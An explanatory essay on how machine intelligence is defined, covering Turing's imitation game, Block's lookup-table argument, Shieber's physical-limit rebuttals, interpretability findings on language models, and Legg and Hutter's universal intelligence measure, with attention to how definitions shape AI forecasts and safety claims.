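# Definitions of machine intelligence and their effect on AI forecasts and safety arguments

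## Performance, capacity and general competence: what the terms mean

Intelligence has no agreed definition, for people or machines. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have used the word to mean skill at particular tasks, the underlying capacity for that skill, speed of learning, or breadth of ability. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) listed about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and thought many of them had the same meaning despite different wording.

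The differences between definitions of intelligence may not matter for most purposes, but they start to matter when someone claims that AI will match human intelligence by a certain year, has already matched it, or would be dangerous if it went far beyond it. Much of that argument relies on the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI of human level and broad scope, which also has no agreed definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI by economically valuable work. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compared three well-known attempts at a definition and concluded that they describe three different quantities.

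The same paper considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks whether it holds under several kinds of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, it held only under the performance-based kind. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the detailed verdicts deserve some caution. The split between definitions is still hard to dispute, because a definition based on results requires different evidence from one based on speed of learning.

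### Three kinds of definition

A *performance definition* equates intelligence with the quality of what a system produces on given tasks, regardless of how the system produces it. J. A. Horst's entry in Legg and Hutter's collection is an example: "the successful (i.e., goal-achieving) performance of the system in a complicated environment". By this standard, a program that beats the world chess champion is more intelligent at chess than the champion, whether it plans ahead or just searches very fast.

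A *capacity definition* treats intelligence as an underlying power of the system. Results are evidence of that power but may understate or overstate it. The American Heritage Dictionary, for example, defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge."

A definition in terms of *general competence* asks how well a system does across a wide range of tasks or environments. H. Masum's version is "doing well at a broad range of tasks". Legg and Hutter's own, which they also turned into a formula, is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Here the chess program fares badly. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a chapter in a French AI safety centre's textbook, plots performance and generality on separate axes, and puts the game-playing program AlphaZero above every human being on roughly 0.01% of cognitive tasks. (Nobody has counted the cognitive tasks; the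 figure gives a sense of scale.)

People who work on safety often care little how a system gets its results. CeSIA argues that if a system can plan, manipulate or deceive well enough to do harm, the harm is the same whether the skill comes from "true intelligence" or from pattern matching. That seems right, but the argument is about what a system *can* do, and a test shows only what the system did during the test. To infer what it can do from what it did, a tester needs some notion of capacity.

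### Latent ability and learning ability

Writers shift between two meanings of "capacity", and the dictionary's phrase "acquire and apply" does not distinguish them. *Latent ability* is what a system could do under favourable conditions, whether or not it has shown it. *Learning ability* is how readily a system picks up new skills.

In *Defining intelligence*, the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" by perceiving and thinking. They mean latent ability, and they specify "maximal" because people often don't use their full abilities. Measured intelligence correlates only about 0.45 with how much intellectual activity a person typically does, where 1 would be a perfect match.

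Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, make a similar distinction between competence and performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a false-belief test because the wording confused her. The test checks whether she understands that other people can believe untrue things. A language model may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones.

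In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give the most exact account. They say a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", a word they put in quotation marks because they leave open whether a model is an agent. Their running example is a man called Kevin who has to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may have the ability and still get them wrong in a badly lit room. He may also get every vase right without having the ability, if he has memorised the labels for these particular vases, or if he sorts them by wear and the forgeries happen to be more worn. A tester therefore has to vary the vases and the lighting, or, for a language model, the questions and their wording, before inferring much about ability.

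Definitions of intelligence as the ability to learn are just as old. H. Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and W. F. Dearborn called it "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points to education, where people are more likely to use the word gifted for a fast learner than for a "walking encyclopedia". The best-known definition of this kind in AI is François Chollet's, which equates intelligence with efficiency in acquiring skills.

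Some definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection cover both what a person has learned and what a person could learn. V. A. C. Henmon defines intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". S. S. Colvin calls a person intelligent insofar as he "has learned, or can learn, to adjust himself to his environment". Combining the two causes little trouble when describing people, since quick learners tend to end up knowing a lot. In extreme cases, though, the ability to learn and current ability differ widely. A newborn has enormous learning ability but can do almost nothing. Once its developers have finished training it, a language model may be able to do a great deal yet keep nothing from one conversation to the next.

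If intelligence is lasting learning, a model that has finished training has none while people are using it, which is hard to accept. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), a proposal that draws on thermodynamics, avoids this result by measuring the structure a system has built up separately from how efficiently it adds more. A system that has stopped learning then has zero efficiency at acquiring structure, but "not zero intelligence".

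### Two senses of "functional"

Philosophers of mind use "functional" in a strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes the doctrine that something is a thought or a pain because of the role it plays in the system, not because of its internal constitution. In a deliberately crude version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong, the wish for it to stop, and wincing. Nerve cells can play that role, and on this view, if silicon can play it too, a machine can be in pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) uses mousetraps as a comparison, since anything that traps or kills mice counts as a mousetrap. On a *functional definition* of intelligence, in this sense, a system is intelligent if it has internal states and processes that play the right roles, whatever they are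 made of.

In discussions of AI, "functional" often means only that a system does the job. Sequoia Capital's *2026*, an essay by a venture-capital firm, offers "a functional definition, not a technical definition" of AGI: "the ability to figure things out". This is a performance definition, since the investors care less about how a system figures things out than about whether it does. In philosophy, a functional definition also concerns what happens between input and output. A good actor can wince without pain, and a machine could in principle give intelligent answers by looking them up in an enormous table of stored replies, a case that the philosopher Ned Block made famous.

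### Skill, fluid ability and g

*Skill* is proficiency at a particular kind of task, however it was acquired. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can give a machine as much skill as they like without making it any better at unfamiliar tasks. In people, skill is fairly good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same from a chess program's strength, because its programmers may have done all the general thinking.

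The inference can fail even with people. Gignac and Szodorai describe two college students who practised recalling strings of digits. A typical adult can recall about seven. After about 250 hours of practice, the students could recall 68 and 82, and one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. Such gains hardly transfer to other tasks. In another experiment, training on digits did not improve people's recall of letters. A psychologist who met one of these students without knowing about the practice would probably have thought he had an exceptional memory in general.

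Raymond Cattell drew a related distinction between fluid and crystallised ability. *Fluid ability* is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and *crystallised ability* is accumulated knowledge and skill, such as vocabulary. In people, correlations between broad abilities of this sort typically run from 0.60 to 0.65, so a vocabulary test also gives a fair indication of reasoning ability. The same link may not hold in a system trained on a large part of the internet.

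Scores on nearly all kinds of mental tests correlate positively across people, at around 0.45 to 0.50 on average. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called *g*, for general intelligence, which typically accounts for 35 to 50% of the variation in scores on sets of IQ tests. Some doubt that *g* corresponds to any single thing in the mind. Either way, *g* describes differences between people, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen stressed that nobody could find it by studying one person alone.

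The "general intelligence" in AGI is therefore different from g. AGI names a level of ability, roughly the human one, whereas g is found at every level of human ability, and in dogs and orangutans. Gignac and Szodorai want "AGI" to mean whatever AI systems' scores on different tests have in common, by analogy with g. But even a group of weak systems could have AGI in that sense, which is not what people mean when they forecast its arrival.

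### Benchmarks and proxies

AI researchers mostly measure their systems with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score or exam mark that is read as a sign of intelligence is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the thing of interest. How good a stand-in it is depends on the test's *construct validity*, the degree to which the test measures the property it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language-model benchmarks, treats construct validity as most pressing for abstract abilities such as reasoning, which no one can observe directly. For example, if Kevin's testers give him only vases from the Yuan dynasty, they learn how well he spots Ming forgeries only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike.

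In 1923 the psychologist E. Boring defined intelligence as "what is measured by intelligence tests." Under that definition an intelligence test cannot fail to measure intelligence, but its score gives no information about what the person or machine will do outside the test. Learning that is usually the reason for testing.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two AI systems take the same test of a hundred legal questions, and both score 90%. The first was trained on five thousand similar questions with their answers, while the second was given ten.

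Under a performance definition, they are equal. That is the right conclusion for a law firm that only wants answers to questions of exactly this sort.

If intelligence is defined as learning ability, the second system is far ahead, provided both started with equal prior knowledge. If the second had already been trained on a law library, the ten examples may only have shown it the format of the answers. This is why Chollet wants testers to account for prior knowledge as well as practice.

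Latent ability is harder to determine, because both systems scored 90% under one set of conditions and might score differently under others. The first may have memorised stock answers and would drop to 50% if someone reworded the questions, while the second may have misread an instruction and would otherwise have scored 97%. Gignac and Szodorai, who require the task to be novel, would discount the first system's score as a measure of intelligence, because the test is hardly new to it after five thousand similar examples.

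The systems' general competence remains almost unknown, since each has taken only one test. The first could be more generally competent if its developers trained it just as heavily in fifty other subjects, which would make it a slow learner with very wide competence. We also cannot rank the systems by a functional definition, in the philosophers' sense, until we know how each arrives at its answers and whether anything inside it has the same role as legal reasoning in a lawyer.

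These verdicts lead to different expectations. A forecaster who wants to know how soon AI will take on work with little training data should give more weight to the second system, if its head start was no larger. A regulator worried about the legal advice that either system could give now has no reason so far to treat them differently.

Anyone who calls one of these systems "as intelligent as a lawyer" therefore has to show whether their measure captures intelligence as they define it, and whether their conclusion would change under another definition. The same questions apply to every test, forecast and safety rule that depends on the word "intelligent".

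## Turing's imitation game and Block's lookup-table machine

The best-known way to judge a machine's intelligence is by its output alone. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described an "imitation game" for three players: a man, a woman, and an interrogator who sits in another room and puts typed questions to both. The interrogator has to work out which is the man, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong just as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now called the Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and has to say which is which.

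Turing proposed the game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and not as a definition of intelligence. In a 1952 BBC broadcast he said that asking whether a machine could pass was not the same as asking whether machines think, but was "near enough for our present purposes". He treated playing the game well as sufficient but not necessary, because a machine might think in a way quite unlike a human being and give itself away, for instance by being too good at arithmetic. To win, such a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the answer to an addition comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100, presumably on purpose.

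He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Machines took about 75 years to reach that level. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona.

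Turing anticipated the complaint that a machine might only be parroting. He pointed out that examiners have the same worry about students and deal with it by questioning them face to face. He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that anyone would call a machine that could keep giving such answers "an easy contrivance", like a recording that someone switches on at the right moment.

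### From passing a test to having a capacity

Three decades later, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a recording that could keep up a conversation. He was arguing against behaviourism about intelligence, the view that being intelligent consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He first improved the behaviourist view so that his objection would not depend on careless wording.

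The crudest version of the view defines intelligence as passing the Turing test, which makes the test infallible. A machine that passed by luck would be intelligent, and nobody could say that an intelligent machine had failed because of a blown fuse. Block therefore replaced passing with a *disposition* to pass, which a single result does not settle.

The test also relies on human judges, who may mark down an intelligent machine for its machine-like style or be fooled by a stupid one. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, from the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, so that a sentence with "father" in it might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges still took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time, slightly more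 often than they did GPT-4o with minimal instructions. Block removed the judge by supposing, for the sake of argument, that someone could specify in purely behavioural terms which replies are "sensible".

Requiring a disposition is still too strict, because an intelligent being may have lost the power to move or speak, or may have reasons to appear unintelligent. Block's last revision replaced the disposition with a *capacity*, meaning what the system would do if its input and output organs worked and it had suitable motives. The final definition equates conversational intelligence with the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

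This is a capacity definition in the sense of latent ability, and it resembles Harding and Sharadin's account of what a model would reliably do if it "tried". Block's machine is a counterexample to both performance and capacity definitions, so moving from performance to capacity doesn't answer the objection that performance definitions are too shallow.

### The machine that stores every conversation

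Block's thought experiment starts with all the strings of sentences that two people could type in an hour. The number of strings is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. Block imagines a very large team picking out every string in which the second speaker always says something sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team imagines how one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would answer.

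The machine stores these strings. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way for an hour.

If the team has done its job, the machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might say, so it has the capacity described in Block's definition. Yet it only matches strings, and Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, someone on the team thought of that pun for that conversation.

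Block argues that adding a condition about what goes on inside doesn't change the meaning of "intelligent", because ordinary usage already allows facts about someone's method to overrule an impressive performance. In his example, a man called Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know this, we stop treating his play as evidence of talent, and we do so without changing the meaning of any word.

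The machine would also do well on a test of learning, provided the test fit within the hour. A judge could explain the rules of an invented card game and then play it with the machine. The machine would play without having learned anything, because its table would include conversations in which Aunt Bertha learns the game. Chollet's definition handles this case better because it takes into account what a system has before the test begins, and this machine already has every answer.

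### How large the table would be

Block started from an old estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

The team could save a great deal of space by storing the conversations as a branching tree, with a single reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's fifty sentences would then multiply the possibilities, and on Block's figures the total would fall to about 10⁷⁵⁰, which is still far too many to store.

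The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a more careful estimate in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He assumed the judge could type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly using a list of 10,000 common words. This gives about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs in a single turn and more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ over fifty turns. (McDermott prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which is less than his own figures imply.) Even the entries for the first turn would not fit into the observable universe at one per cubic Planck length, a volume far smaller than any known particle. By McDermott's figures, the observable universe contains only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths.

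### What the machine proves

Block replied that the size of the table did not matter, because his argument needs the machine to be only logically possible. The view he was attacking is a claim about what intelligence *is*, and one coherent counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He compared the view to a definition of life that turned out to include paper clips. We could reject that definition without having a better one. Block also speculated that the machine might be physically possible after all, if matter in some part of the universe is infinitely divisible.

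Block concluded that two systems could have the same behaviour, and the same capacity for behaviour, while only one of them is intelligent, because they process information differently. He called this doctrine *psychologism*. He extended the argument beyond conversation by arguing that a being's senses could deliver only a finite number of distinguishable inputs in a given time. A team could then catalogue those inputs too and build a robot that acts like a person in every situation without being intelligent.

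Block's argument does not require an intelligent system to work as humans do. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychology turns out to be very different from ours. He thought calling them unintelligent would be crude chauvinism. One can deny that a lookup table is intelligent without ruling out every other kind of processing. Block also denied that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its programmers. If they gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own.

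The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people often describe Block's "Blockhead" thought experiment as a knockdown objection to Turing's test. The objection is decisive if the test is meant as a definition of intelligence, but it gives no reason to think that any actual machine lacks intelligence, since no actual machine could work as Blockhead does.

Some safety conclusions would hold whether intelligence is defined by behaviour or by internal workings. For an hour, the table could talk somebody into handing over a password as well as a person could, and a regulator concerned only with that hour need not care whether it thinks. But a forecast of the second hour depends on the machine's internal workings, because the table would run out of stored replies, while Aunt Bertha, the person it imitates, would keep talking.

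### Size and speed as evidence

At a conference in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to Block that each extra sentence of conversation multiplies the size of the table. On a view then common in AI research, intelligence serves to avoid that kind of explosion. Dennett therefore suggested defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that accepting this amendment would concede his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He seems to be right about that, but a tester might be able to find out from behaviour alone whether a system meets the condition.

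In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepted that Block's machine is conceivable, so passing a Turing test does not logically guarantee intelligence. He argued that a pass could still give the tester overwhelming evidence against memorisation. He modelled the test on the interactive proof, a method in computer science by which one party convinces another of something through repeated questions, with a small and calculable risk of error.

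He first showed how to infer a general capacity from a sample of conversations. Suppose a system counts as having the capacity if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, and a tester picks *k* of them at random. The chance that a system without the capacity would respond sensibly in more than three quarters of the sample is less than e^(−k/16). This limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

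The next step was to show that a system with this capacity cannot be relying on a table. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) estimates that the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits, then raises that limit to 10²⁰⁰ to be generous. English carries about one bit per character, so each further character doubles the number of conversations that a table has to cover. Even 10²⁰⁰ bits of storage would run out after roughly 670 characters, which is less than a minute of speech.

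A larger store also takes longer to consult, because no signal travels faster than light. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, combined the two limits. If the machine packed one bit into every Planck-sized volume, its best size would be a ball with a radius of about 13 light-seconds, roughly ten times the distance to the Moon. It could keep up a conversation for 27 seconds, or 18 on a stricter estimate of how much information space can hold. A machine with a one-mile radius and a more realistic storage density could converse for less than six seconds.

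The physical part of this argument is hard to fault. The statistical part depends on choosing conversations at random from all the possible ones, but human judges ask familiar questions, and a machine with good answers to those could do much better in the test than outside it. Shieber presented interactive proof as an analogy rather than a formal result about Turing tests. He also left open whether some unintelligent mechanism other than a lookup table might pass.

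Dennett, whom Shieber quotes as calling the test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking", did not regard it as behaviourist. In *Turing's Brainchild*, he described the idea behind it as simply scientific: whatever thinking is, it should have objective effects that we can observe. On this reading, good conversation is evidence of intelligence but does not constitute it. Evidence can be very strong even if we can imagine it misleading us, and Block's machine is a poor reason to distrust this evidence because it would be too big to fit in the universe.

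### Does a functional definition escape?

Functionalists can agree with nearly everything Block says about his machine. They think behaviourism is guilty of "liberalism", Block's term in *Troubles with Functionalism* for ascribing mental properties to things that don't have them. A functional definition also considers the states between input and output, and the machine seems to have the wrong ones.

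If the judge mentions that his name is Pradeep, a person who hears this forms a belief, and that one belief can lead her to greet him by name, ask how he spells it or notice if he later signs off as Michael. The table contains a vast number of separate entries with "Pradeep" in them, but nothing in the machine connects them, so no state of the machine plays the role of a belief about his name. The philosophers Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson defend an argument of this kind, which McDermott quotes and rejects.

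McDermott starts with an ordinary program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and is assumed to be intelligent. Programmers often speed up software by "unrolling" a loop, which means writing out its steps one after another so that the computer doesn't have to keep checking whether to repeat them. Because the conversation lasts only an hour, an automatic procedure could in principle unroll the whole program and work out every possible result in advance, producing the lookup table. Each change preserves the program's behaviour, and McDermott sees no point at which the intelligence could have disappeared, so the table may be a bizarre, short-lived version of an intelligent program.

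This shows that the table's history matters less than Block's story about the programmers suggests, but it is less convincing as a defence of the table's intelligence. Many small changes can add up to a large one even if we can't say exactly where the boundary is. Here the procedure gradually moves all the work from the conversation to the preparation. By the end, nothing that happens while the judge is typing resembles working out a reply, and a functionalist has good reason to care about that.

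Block doubted that the right network of internal roles was enough for a mind, so he did not think his example vindicated functionalism. He described a robot that works out what you would say by consulting a complete theory of your psychology, and found it "hardly obvious" that the robot would be thinking. (According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that this went too far.) The lookup table is therefore a strong argument against defining intelligence by behaviour, but it leaves open which internal facts matter.

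### Do language models look up their answers?

Shieber's arithmetic shows that language models do not literally "only memorise", as some people say they do. Those people are making something like Block's charge against real machines. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, holds about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits at 16 bits each. A pure lookup table of that size could cover around 44 characters of conversation, or nine words, and a table a thousand times larger would cover about ten more characters. Language models can hold coherent conversations thousands of words long.

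The weaker charge that language models rely partly on stored text and simple tricks is harder to dismiss. Block suggested that a hybrid of ELIZA's tricks and a fairly small stock of stored conversations might do as well as ordinary people, who get bored and stop paying attention. Language models do store some of their training text word for word. One difficulty with treating exam results as evidence of intelligence is that a model may simply recall the answer to a question that appeared in its training text. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability either, because the test conditions can hide it. To find out whether a model is relying on recall, researchers have to ask questions it cannot have seen or examine its internal workings.

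In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny network of the same basic design as a language model to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, using 30% of the possible pairs. At first the network got these pairs right and did badly on the rest, so it had memorised them. After much more training it got the rest right too. When the researchers examined its internal workings, they found that it represented numbers as angles and added them by rotating around a circle.

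On the training pairs, the network gave the same answers at both stages but produced them by very different means, which makes it a real example of Block's distinction. Its answers to new pairs did differ between the stages, much as Shieber would expect. New inputs would not expose the method of Block's machine, but only because its table already has an entry for every input.

Full-sized language models are much harder to analyze. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of the processing in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas, then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. This experiment couldn't be done on Block's table, which has no intermediate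 step to replace.

The same researchers also found something like a lookup table. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another supplied its last digit from stored results for adding single digits, much as schoolchildren recall 6 + 9. The model also used these stored results in very different settings, such as predicting the year in a journal citation. Such a table is very different from Block's table of finished conversations because a system can apply a few stored results to many new problems.

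These findings show that some of what happens inside a language model generalises, but not how much. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they studied a single model that others have since overtaken. There is also no agreed standard for judging the findings. Block said his machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admitted he could not say much about what that richness was. Someone who accepts his argument can therefore reject the comparison between a language model and a toaster and still not know whether the model thinks.

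## Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the best-known formal definition of general competence. It scores a system only by how well it performs, averaged over every environment that a computer could simulate. When critics raised Block's lookup table as an objection, Legg and Hutter replied that they did not care how a machine worked, so long as it could solve a huge range of problems.

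Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and looked for common features. All ten treat intelligence as a property of someone dealing with an environment. They tie it to success, which presupposes a goal, and they stress learning and adaptation. People would not need to learn or adapt if they knew their environment in advance, so a definition has to cover many possible environments. Legg and Hutter therefore defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, the sentence that appears in their collection of definitions.

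### From the sentence to the formula

To express this mathematically, Legg and Hutter borrowed a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An *agent* and an *environment* take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward indicates how well the agent is doing, so the tester doesn't have to explain the goal in words, which would not work with a dog and might not work with a machine.

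Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, it may be better to guess none or two, and a good player will notice this after a while and switch. The player doesn't know at the start whether the coins are fair, so the winnings depend partly on how fast the player learns.

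The formula adds up an agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, described by the probability that it takes each action after any given history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, described by the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
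- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen *reference machine*, an idealised general-purpose computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

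The formula must weight environments unequally, because equal weights on infinitely many environments would not give a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, which they justify by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 counts as wrong on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter's weighting likewise favours agents that expect simple patterns.

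Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. An environment with very intricate rules is still trivially easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter compared how some agents would score. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it would earn high rewards in the chess environment but very little anywhere else. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward in the past would score higher. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier and that no computer can run. AIXI considers every environment consistent with its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

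Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score. People should cope with very simple environments, but much of the brain specialises in information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether some learning algorithms might come close to a human score. Human level is therefore not a known point on this scale, which makes the formula hard to use for forecasting when AI will reach it.

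### A toy calculation

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. A specialist earns the maximum reward in A and nothing in B or C, while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

| | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | |
| Specialist's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist's reward | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

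The specialist scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the generalist scores 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.5. By this measure they are equally intelligent, although most people would call only the second one general.

Now suppose we score the same two agents using program lengths from a different reference machine, on which A takes 3 bits, B still takes 2 and C takes 1. The specialist's score drops to 0.125 and the generalist's rises to 0.6125. On a third machine, where the lengths are 1, 3 and 4 bits, the specialist scores 0.5 and the generalist 0.375.

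### The choice of reference machine

Any general-purpose computer can run programs written for another if it first loads a translator. Switching machines therefore changes K by no more than the length of the translator, and Legg and Hutter call K "nearly independent" of the machine. This is reasonable for long programs, since a hundred extra bits hardly matter in a program of a million bits. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Two extra bits cut the weight of environment A to a quarter in the toy case, and a hundred would divide it by about 10³⁰.

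Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents could change with the reference machine, but expected little effect on highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect can be large. Their example is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows one particular policy, but gives no reward after the agent first departs from it. If the reference machine has a very short program for this environment, following the policy is close to the best that any agent can do, and the policy can be any computable one, including doing nothing.

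Leike and Hutter also showed that changing the machine can give AIXI a very low score. If AIXI's first action on the old machine would be to go left, someone can choose a new machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where going left leads to zero reward forever and any other move leads to the maximum. The old AIXI then scores close to 0, while other agents score close to 1. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

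Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and one could object that nobody would choose them, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring a short translator to and from some ordinary machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide which machine is ordinary.

Legg and Joel Veness report some practical evidence on the other side in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They generated random environments on a simple reference machine and tested several learning programs in them. The programs they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. Apart from those variations, it was the first and only machine they tried. This suggests that people who choose a simple machine in good faith may get sensible rankings of simple agents, but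 it doesn't give the score an objective basis.

### Generality depends on the choice of tasks

Choosing a reference machine in effect means deciding how much each environment counts. Anyone who averages results over many tasks makes a similar decision, even without a formula. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system generally intelligent has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a *task distribution* (which tasks count and how often each comes up).

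One of Majumdar's proofs considers a system that does well on one task and badly on another. The system counts as general if the distribution contains only the first task, but not if it contains only the second. The proof is correct but shows little, because nobody would accept a single task as a test of generality.

Another of his results is more useful. Suppose AGI requires success on 95% of tasks, and there is at least one task that the system fails. Shifting slightly more than 5% of the weight to that task is enough to disqualify the system, however well it did before. (Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" shifts can do this, but his proof uses a shift larger than the failure rate that the definition allows.)

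He concludes that a safety guarantee must specify the tasks it covers, and that AGI timelines that don't specify a distribution are "category errors". The point about safety seems right, since a system that behaves well on testers' tasks may not behave well on users' tasks. The point about timelines goes too far. A forecast of when AI will do better than people on every task on a list doesn't need weights, because AI would then come out ahead however we weighted the tasks. The weights matter when each side is better at something, as with the specialist and the generalist.

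Legg and Hutter can't rank agents by whether one does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, because their set of environments is too broad. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent outperforms another in this sense across that set. For any agent, some environment rewards its choice and punishes a rival's different choice.

A single average can also give the same score to agents with quite different profiles. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) raises this objection and proposes examining how performance varies across tasks arranged by difficulty. That would help distinguish the two toy agents, but someone would still have to choose the tasks at each level of difficulty.

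The "wide range" of environments in Legg and Hutter's definition is also narrower in practice than it sounds. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's results in environments at or below 100 bits almost completely determine its score. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) roughly estimated that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight. An agent that was brilliant at complex tasks but bad at simple ones would therefore score poorly. Leaving out the simplest environments would help, but the cut-off would be arbitrary, and the test would no longer work for systems of low intelligence.

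### Calculating the score, and the cost of computation

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can compute K in every case. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those may run forever, and there is no general way to tell which.

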